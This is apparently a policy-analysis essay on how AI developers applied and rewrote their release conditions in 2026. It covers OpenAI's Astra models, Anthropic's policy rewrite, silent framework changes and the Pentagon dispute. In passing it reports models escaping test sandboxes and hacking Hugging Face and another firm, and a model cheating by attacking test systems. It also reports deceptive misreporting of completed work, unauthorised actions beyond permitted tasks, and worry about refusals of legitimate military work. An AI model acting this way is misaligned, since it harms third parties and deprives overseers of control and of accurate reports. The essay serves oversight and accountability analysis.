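OpenAI denied breaking its framework. In the system card, it acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any such model needed these safeguards for internal use. It said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. But OpenAI also admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. Its monitoring of internal use only reviewed actions afterwards,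 and it conceded that this would be inadequate for the formal safeguards report that internal deployment could require.

Nolan (2026) reports the critics' response in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. The allegation matters legally because California now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

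The allegation remains unproven, and OpenAI's reading may be what its staff intended. But OpenAI published that reading in the system card released with the model, so nobody outside the company could dispute it beforehand. OpenAI followed the looser reading of unclear wording, although it could not properly test whether the model met the exception. A cautious developer would follow the stricter reading until it had amended the text.

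The dispute returned in July, after OpenAI revealed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had only just released, and a stronger system that was still unreleased had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), several experts said the models appeared to have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified suitable safeguards. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, agreed but acknowledged a possible loophole. One route to Critical requires a model to create working attacks "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough.

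OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical and said that it was conducting a thorough review. It later paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI called Astra, which was not involved in the attack, the first model it was designating as Critical, so the unreleased system evidently never received that designation. If that system did meet the definition, OpenAI's framework failed to trigger even after an attack on another company, the clearest evidence yet of a dangerous ability.

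### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI acted without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also promised to slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

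More testing settled the matter. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra clearly outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

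Experts also directed the model at a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI now had to guard against criminals using the model and against the model taking unauthorised actions by itself. In tests that tried to trick the models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also ran tests based on the Hugging Face attack, giving the models extremely hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests and Astra never did, although a model that recognised the trap would get the same perfect score. OpenAI added monitors that check the model's reasoning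 and actions and can stop a task.

In the same document that designated Astra as Critical, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The model went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers and warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

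This case is the best evidence from 2026 that a published condition can restrain a developer. OpenAI named a threshold, slowed down when it could not rule out that the model had reached it, and withheld part of the product after release. The 27 days between the announcement and the launch are only a rough measure of the delay, since OpenAI would have spent some of that time on ordinary preparation. OpenAI also judged both the danger and the remedy itself, and published the two judgments together.

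The pauses in training are harder to credit to the framework. OpenAI stopped certain training runs for two weeks in response to the Hugging Face attack, to improve the isolation and monitoring of its systems. It held back larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the largest on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical. The framework required safeguards during development, which was also a reason to pause, but OpenAI had an urgent reason to repair its test environment even without it.

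### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, shortly before its planned October release. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

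OpenAI had reason to want GPT-6.1 Astra on the market. The model was more persistent at completing tasks and corrected an earlier tendency towards what Jain called "laziness". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* notes that Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same day, just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. OpenAI planned to train the underlying model further for use in later GPT-6 versions. Some news reports call the decision a delay and others call it a cancellation, but the difference may not matter much if customers eventually get a retrained successor under another name.

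It is less clear which rule the model failed. Jain referred to the company's standards for safety and alignment, and the news accounts mention neither a capability threshold nor a pass mark. The framework may still have influenced the decision. In September OpenAI had written that a model with Critical cyber capabilities needed to meet a very high standard of alignment, because such a model could do serious damage without any malicious user. A successor to Astra would presumably have had to meet the same standard. If so, OpenAI applied a release condition whose content only its own staff knew. Without the failure rates or the standard, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra narrowly missed a fixed limit or management became more cautious that month.

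Management had reasons to be more cautious. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI in June and was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A Senate subcommittee planned a hearing on rogue AI agents the same week.

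### Meta's Muse and Anthropic's autumn pause

In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. His statement does not establish which test the model failed, or whether it had reached the High risk level at which Meta's framework rules out release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists an August incident in which a Muse model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing. Meta blamed Irregular, the firm running the tests, for a misconfiguration that let the model reach the internet. The breach is a plausible reason for the delay, but this is a guess. Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while answering calls for an industry-wide slowdown, and it helped his argument that companies could manage the risks themselves.

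Anthropic announced a broader pause on 30 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused general release of new advanced models and delayed the first stage of training its next one from November to January. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic had postponed some launches because its safeguards were not strong enough to prevent misuse. It was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety projects.

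Amodei attributed the six-week training delay to a wish for higher standards, not to any particular incident. He said it would last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He considered six weeks substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Amodei described the new measures as voluntary, even though Anthropic had crossed its automated research threshold earlier that month. The postponed launches look more like the result of an ordinary release condition, since they depended on safeguards that were not ready. But Anthropic chose to apply that condition, as it had with Mythos Preview, and can decide when the condition has been met.

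| Case | What testing or events showed | What the company withheld | How long | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI could not rule out High cyber capability | Nothing, though it added safeguards | No delay announced | Yes for misuse safeguards; disputed for misalignment safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Found and exploited unknown flaws in major systems | General release | About two months from the announcement | No, according to Anthropic |
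| GPT-6 Astra | Reached Critical cyber capability | The release, then its strongest cyber functions | 27 days; longer for the restricted functions | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception and unauthorised actions | The planned October release | Open-ended | Possibly; OpenAI cited its own standards |
| Meta's Muse | Unclear | A launch | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's newest models, November | Safeguards against misuse were too weak | General release | Open-ended | Apparently not; Amodei called the measures voluntary |

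### Why did the companies hold back?

A release condition gives the public little protection if it works only when a company already has other reasons for caution. It therefore matters how much of the restraint of 2026 would have happened without the frameworks.

The framework is a good explanation for why OpenAI slowed down for Astra, because the company took the steps it prescribes for a Critical model. But the same framework was in force in July, when critics argued that the unreleased system in the Hugging Face attack was already Critical. OpenAI may have treated Astra differently because it was more capable, or because the attack had made the company more careful in applying its rules. The unreleased system's test results would help to settle this. If that system performed about as well as Astra on the same expert-led tests, the framework alone cannot explain why OpenAI slowed down only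 for Astra.

Fear of legal liability could also account for the change. On 4 August, three days before OpenAI announced the Astra slowdown, state attorneys general wrote to the company about the attack and demanded all materials on its policies for safe evaluations and on any internal recommendations for extra safeguards (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). A company that must hand over such records has a strong incentive to follow its own rules. But three days is a short time to test a model and plan new controls, so OpenAI probably had worrying results before the letter arrived. If its Safety Advisory Group recommended the slowdown in July, the case that the framework caused it would be much stronger. A sudden change in the group's advice after 4 August would suggest that fear of liability was the cause.

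Both explanations can be true. Once a state can fine a developer for breaking its published framework, fear of liability is one way the framework works.

Security incidents best explain the pauses in OpenAI's training, which came soon after the discovery of its agents' misconduct. They cannot explain every case, because Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview three months before the Hugging Face attack. A useful comparison would be a model that performs badly in tests during a period without incidents. If developers release such models once the public is paying less attention, the caution of 2026 was mostly a reaction to that year's embarrassing incidents.

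Sceptics have long suspected that developers withhold models partly for publicity. In 2019, OpenAI initially held back GPT-2, a text generator, as too dangerous to release. Bau (2026) recalls wondering at the time whether that decision was meaningful. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, argues that Anthropic's decision was different because GPT-2 proved harmless and OpenAI had acted on a general precaution, whereas Mythos Preview could have given attackers unknown flaws in nearly all important software. He is right that the evidence of danger was far more concrete. But a company can also benefit from a decision it made for good reasons. In October, Amodei mentioned the four-month delay while rebutting Calvin's charge that Anthropic mainly wanted to win the race to superintelligence.

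The financial evidence on reputation is weak. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the November pause, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Investors may have welcomed the pause or bought for unrelated reasons, and Amodei called the delays costly. Knowing how often companies hold models back without telling anyone would be more informative. Quiet delays would count against the publicity explanation, but outsiders rarely hear of them, so the public record probably overstates the share of delays that companies announce.

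A less flattering explanation for the limited release of Mythos Preview is that Anthropic may have been short of computing power. Material leaked before the launch described the model as very expensive to run and said the company wanted to make it more efficient before any general release. Limiting access to a few partners would have saved a great deal of computing power regardless of the model's cyber capabilities. But if cost had been the only problem, Anthropic could have charged more or rationed use. Only concern about misuse explains why it later released Fable 5 with cyber tasks blocked for the public but allowed for trusted partners. Cost could still have affected the release date. Internal records of when the safeguards passed their tests and when enough computing power became available would show which one Anthropic was waiting for.

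Computing cost explains very little about the restrictions on Astra, since OpenAI offered the model to its paying customers within days and restricted only the most dangerous functions. Cost is also a poor explanation for GPT-6.1 Astra, because the reported failures concerned honesty and permission. The more serious doubt in that case is whether OpenAI would have applied the same standard without a lawsuit, a training pause and a White House meeting. To find out, an auditor would need the test results, the record of who argued for release, and the standard as OpenAI wrote it before the tests.

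## Can a developer simply rewrite its own conditions?

A developer can rewrite its release conditions whenever it chooses. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. No regulator or customer has to agree. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to explain such changes publicly, but often readers can find out what changed only by comparing the old and new documents line by line.

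### Measuring silent changes

Zhu made that comparison for twelve revisions by seven developers, tracing 710 commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who was involved, how firmly it bound the developer, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Zhu then read the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and asked whether someone who read only that account would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

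In an invented example, a developer alters eight commitments and adds two, making ten material changes. Its changelog describes four of them clearly and omits three. It mentions the other three only by topic, much as Microsoft announced that it was "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework when it moved its reviews from every six months to every twelve. Under Zhu's strict standard, a change is silent unless the changelog makes it clear, so six of the ten changes (60%) are silent. Under the lenient standard, only the three omitted changes (30%) are silent.

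The real results were close to this example. On the strict standard, 252 of 392 material changes (64%) were silent, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 69%. On the lenient standard, 30% were silent. Both rates cover only eight of the twelve revisions, because xAI published no account of its four.

Some of the silent changes concerned thresholds and outside scrutiny. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, for example to double the rate of 2020–2024. The next version replaced the figure and dates with "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling access for outside researchers and governments when it released models. In April 2025 it replaced this promise with a clause that left third-party evaluation to its own discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog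 mentioned the change.

Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The frameworks also added 173 commitments. When these are included, the share falls to just under half of all material changes, so the 75% figure is not enough to establish that the frameworks became weaker overall.

Developers were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, against 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient standard, the figures were nearly equal (33% and 30%), which means that developers mentioned the topic about as often in either case but were less likely to make the change clear when they were weakening a commitment. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything. The employees who write changelogs may be more eager to describe new measures they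 have worked on.

These percentages are best treated as approximate. Zhu, the sole author, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. A Claude model, made by one of the companies under study, did the first coding, and other Claude runs checked it. No second person coded the changes independently. The strict figure is safer to rely on because it moved only from 67% to 64% as Zhu reconsidered disputed cases, while the lenient figure fell from 53% to 30%.

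Eight revisions is also a small sample. The gap between weakenings and strengthenings appears in seven of them, but some contained only two or four strengthened commitments. Zhu did not compare AI developers with companies in other industries, which may be no better at describing their revisions.

Zhu proposes a legal duty to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it makes the commitment stricter or looser, in a form that readers can check against the text. California and the European Union already require developers to explain their revisions, but a general explanation can satisfy both requirements. A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, would fulfil most of the duty Zhu proposes. When Anthropic updated its policy from version 3.0 to 3.1, its redline marked all five material changes, while its two written summaries left two of them unclear. Even the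 redline did not show whether those two made the policy stricter or looser.

A complete list would make a rewrite visible but would not prevent it. In 2026 Meta replaced "Do not release", its rule for models at the High risk level, with "Deploy with mitigations", and stated the change plainly in its changelog. Meta now promises to release such a model only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. In June, xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often its models could lie in an honesty test, and published no account of the change. Although Meta was much more open, both companies were equally free to make their changes.

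### How Anthropic changed its pause commitment

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. This revision made 86 material changes, more than any other in Zhu's study. Anthropic has published redlined versions of five of its revisions, but not of this one. It did explain its reasoning at length, and was open about the most important change, which was dropping its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

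Anthropic had already weakened that promise once, in October 2024, when it replaced its original commitment to pause or delay with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until the required safeguards were ready. In the changelog, Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It could defend that description, since any temporary measures had to give the same level of assurance as the ones they replaced, but Zhu found no acknowledgement in Anthropic's account that the wording on pausing had changed.

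Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, of May 2025, was the last before the rewrite and still contained firm rules for a model whose safeguards were not ready. The table compares those rules with version 3.0.

| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A released model lacks the required safeguards | Use equally strong interim measures, or withdraw the model | Maintain planned safeguards; promise to delay only in two competitive situations |
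| A model in training needs stronger security | Pause training until the security is in place | Promise to delay only in the same two situations |
| Tests cannot show that a model is safely below a threshold | Treat the model as having crossed it | No general rule |
| A rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own requirements | Anthropic does not promise to meet its industry-wide standard alone |
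| Publication of a new version | Before it takes effect | On or before the day it takes effect |

Under the old policy, Anthropic would stop unless it could justify an exception, whereas under the new one it continues unless one of two unusual situations arises. Anthropic also dropped the rule that inconclusive tests should be resolved in favour of caution, which may matter nearly as much.

Anthropic also dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, a change that Zhu classes as silent. In version 2.2, the list had one entry, cyber operations. Anthropic had promised to assess the danger and to consider phased releases or tiered access for models with advanced cyber abilities. Six weeks after dropping the list, it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of those abilities. The old commitment would not have required the restriction, but outsiders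 would have had a published text to judge the decision against.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reading

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. Such uncertain results made a weak case for governments and rivals to act, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Future models might also need safeguards that no single company could provide. Anthropic cited the think tank RAND, which considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and says it will likely require help from national security agencies.

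To its credit, Anthropic chose not to define its future requirements so loosely that it would always meet them, because it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. But a company that cannot build a safeguard can still stop, so technical difficulty alone does not explain why Anthropic gave up the promise to pause. The explanation has to be competition. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen".

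The old policy may also have discouraged honesty. GovAI points out that it gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger burdensome obligations. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its automated research threshold fits this argument. The company could be candid because the finding did not require it to withhold a model, but that also meant the finding gave the public less protection.

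Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He took significant responsibility for the change and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. He also accepted that people could easily have seen the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

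Critics considered Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy a broken promise. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who followed the company closely believed that it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had explicitly told him to hold the company to the policy, rather than to any vaguer promises it might have made. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader of the LessWrong copy of thezvi's essay asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance.

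Before the change, a commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* warned that people were reading the policy as a promise to pause until safeguards were good enough, and said Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

The policy's text supports Karnofsky on the narrow question of what Anthropic was entitled to do. Version 2.2 included a procedure for changing the policy and a warning that the company might lower its requirements if a rival went ahead. The critics have the better case on the policy's purpose. A promise to pause is useful mainly when a company would rather continue, which is also when it has the most reason to revise the promise. If employees presented the policy as firmer than an ordinary plan, outsiders who relied on it have reason to trust future promises less, including those from other companies.

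### Did the Pentagon cause the change?

The timing of version 3.0, which weakened Anthropic's best-known safety promise, invites suspicion. Anthropic published it on the day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms for using Claude, though the government was pressing Anthropic to relax different limits.

The company blamed competition. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement to Business Insider citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models, Futurism reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive similarly thought unilateral commitments made no sense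 "if competitors are blazing ahead". These statements alone do not settle the company's motive, since a company under pressure from the Pentagon might well prefer to talk about its competitors.

The length of the preparation is better evidence. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, since early 2025, before the Pentagon made its demand. The idea behind the change also predates the dispute, because the May 2025 edition already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards in response to a rival.

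The content of the revision does not fit the theory either. Version 3.0 changed the conditions for training and releasing future models, not the disputed use restrictions, and Anthropic then refused to allow the uses the Pentagon demanded. If Anthropic had wanted to placate the government, it would probably have loosened those restrictions instead of giving up a different promise.

Pressure from the Pentagon probably did not cause the change, but it could have affected the timing or final wording. Anthropic settled on the overhaul only in the months before publication, when relations with the Pentagon may already have been difficult. It has not published dated drafts or the board's deliberations. A 2025 draft without the general promise to pause would rule out pressure in 2026 as the reason for removing it, but if the promise stayed in the drafts until early 2026, pressure would be a much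 more plausible cause.

The government did influence the decision indirectly. Anthropic named the anti-regulatory climate among its reasons, and argued that it could not be cautious alone while Washington declined to require the same caution of every developer. A government can weaken a release condition by failing to regulate, even if it never asks a developer to drop it.

### Clauses about rivals

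Other developers have written the competition argument into their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI added its exception for cases where a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It listed this change in its changelog, but not the loss of outside access. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in September 2025, lets the company consider how much risk its model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose. According to Zhu, the previous version had no such provision.

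These clauses differ in how early they take effect. OpenAI's requires a rival to have released a dangerous system, an event outsiders can at least partly check. Anthropic's clause of May 2025 could apply when a rival was merely "on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent measures, so a forecast about a competitor's unfinished model might have been enough. If it used the clause, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

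There is a sensible argument for such clauses. Suppose a rival's model already gives anyone detailed help with a known biological weapon. If a second developer withholds a similar model, a terrorist can still use the first one. A rule that required the developer to withhold its model anyway would make it lose customers and influence, with very little benefit to the public.

The argument is much weaker for dangers that a rival's release does not duplicate. If a developer's model might sabotage the developer's research or attack other companies' computers, stopping removes that danger, whatever rivals do. The same is true of a model that can find software flaws no other model can. A clause that relaxed every safeguard because of one rival's careless release would therefore go too far.

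Such clauses can also spread a lapse from one company to the next. If developer A releases a model with weak filters, B may relax its own filters to match, and C can then cite both to justify doing the same. Each company would be following its framework, but standards across the industry would fall to those of the least careful developer. Each developer also decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable", often without seeing how they work.

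### When one company's restraint can last

A simple game illustrates the problem. Two developers, A and B, each have a model whose safeguards are not ready, and each can either wait or release it immediately. The numbers below are hypothetical and represent how good each outcome is for each company, excluding harm to the public.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
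| A releases | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by releasing whether B waits (4 instead of 3) or releases (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both release and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If only A has a release condition, A gets 0 and has a strong incentive to rewrite the condition.

A penalty for releasing too early can change this result. Suppose fines, lawsuits or lost customers lower the value of releasing by 2 points. Releasing is then worth 2 if the rival waits and −1 if the rival releases, while waiting is still worth 3 or 0. Waiting is better in both cases, so A would keep its condition even if B did not. With these numbers, any penalty above 1 point is enough. The penalty would have to come from outside the framework, because a company can't reliably punish itself under a policy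 it is free to amend.

Repeated competition can help too. Suppose the developers face the same choice with every new model, and each waits only if the other has waited every time before. A developer that keeps waiting gets 3 each round, while one that stops waiting gets 4 once and 1 in every later round. If d is the weight a developer gives to each round relative to the one before, waiting is worth 3/(1 − d) and stopping is worth 4 + d/(1 − d). Waiting is better when d is above one third, so the developers need to care only moderately about the future.

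But this works only if each company can tell whether the other waited, and if both expect the competition to continue. A developer may instead believe that the first company to automate its research will gain a permanent lead. It would then have little reason to worry about later rounds of competition, so its restraint would be least reliable with the models that might matter most.

A developer with a large lead loses less by waiting. If B has nothing comparable to release, A gives up only 1 point by waiting, and concern for the public or fear of a scandal may outweigh that loss. This helps explain how Anthropic could hold back Mythos Preview. OpenAI's shorter delay of GPT-6 Astra suggests that a company can also wait a few weeks in a closer race, but a condition that might require a year's delay would be far harder for one company to keep.

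The two situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay follow this logic. Anthropic loses little by delaying when it is clearly ahead, and its promise to match careful competitors gives them some reason to stay careful. But if two evenly matched developers both adopted these rules, and neither could yet make a strong safety case, neither would have promised to stop.

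## What happened when the Pentagon demanded that limits on Claude be removed?

While Anthropic was rewriting its framework, the Pentagon was pressing it to drop its restrictions on what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human involvement. In response, the government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and by October 2026 the Pentagon said it had stopped.

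Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account. The court ruled mostly for Anthropic, but neither side disputed most of the facts it relied on.

### The agreement and its limits

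According to the same court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. In July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into its work. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among the military's uses of Claude.

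Claude Gov had fewer restrictions than the commercial version. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter a model after delivering it or shut it down. A monitor scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. If an official had used Claude to track Americans, Anthropic could have found out only from someone in the government or at a contractor.

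The two limits also left the military considerable freedom. In a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, Amodei discussed a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people. He did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but said such use would not have violated the limits.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" clause covering the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of the restrictions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include such a clause.

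From December to early March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

Anthropic's reason for the weapons limit was technical. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei argued that frontier systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". If a model mistakes a bus for a troop carrier in a satellite image, an analyst may catch the error, but nobody would have the chance to catch it if the model were running a fully autonomous weapon.

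Anthropic argued that AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. If an agency lawfully bought the location records of millions of people, its analysts could follow only a few of them, but a model could reconstruct everyone's movements. Anthropic also worried that Claude might retrieve far more information about Americans than the user intended, and so accidentally break civil liberties laws.

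The Pentagon denied wanting to do either thing. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier set terms for military decisions. Michael's most telling example came from a meeting on 4 December, where he recalled Anthropic's leaders saying that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An officer with minutes to respond to an attack can't wait for a company's permission. But Anthropic was also offering flexibility, since an emergency exception loosens a limit.

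The Pentagon also feared that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people would die as a result. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary of the September appeals court ruling, the government cited as evidence Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential military operation would violate its terms of use.

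Other facts in the California record weaken both points. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), apparently the agency in question, had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The complaint about an operation appears to rest on a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Before the government acted, Amodei had confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to its tools being used in that operation.

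The Pentagon's fear is reasonable even without those incidents, because any model trained to refuse some requests may refuse a legitimate one at a bad moment. Fortune reported that Anthropic restricted the two uses through both its contracts and safeguards built into its models. Deleting the two contract clauses would not have changed how Claude behaved. To reduce the risk of refusals, the Pentagon would have needed more of the testing that it and its cloud providers already did before deploying each new version, or a differently trained model. An "all lawful uses" clause would have helped mainly by strengthening the Pentagon's case for demanding such a model.

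### From the ultimatum to the removal of Claude

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the department's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency-powers law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

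The Pentagon sent what officials called their "best and final offer" the following night, according to CBS reporting relayed by Common Dreams. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic said the new language "made virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses, but that it was not walking away from the talks. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this meant that a firm selling boots to the army could not use Claude to answer customers' emails.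 The government's lawyer later conceded in court that this wider ban had no legal effect.

Civilian agencies acted within days. The Treasury ended its use of Claude, the Department of Health and Human Services began disabling it, and the Energy Department's nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders to Anthropic.

The talks continued after Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. In a memo supporting it, Michael had described Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days after writing the memo, he told Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here." The email suggests that little disagreement over wording remained. The California district court pointed out that it also makes it hard to believe Michael feared sabotage by Anthropic.

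On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and that day Michael told Bloomberg News that the lawsuit would not change the Pentagon's decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Official Sees Little Chance to Revive Anthropic AI Deal* (2026).

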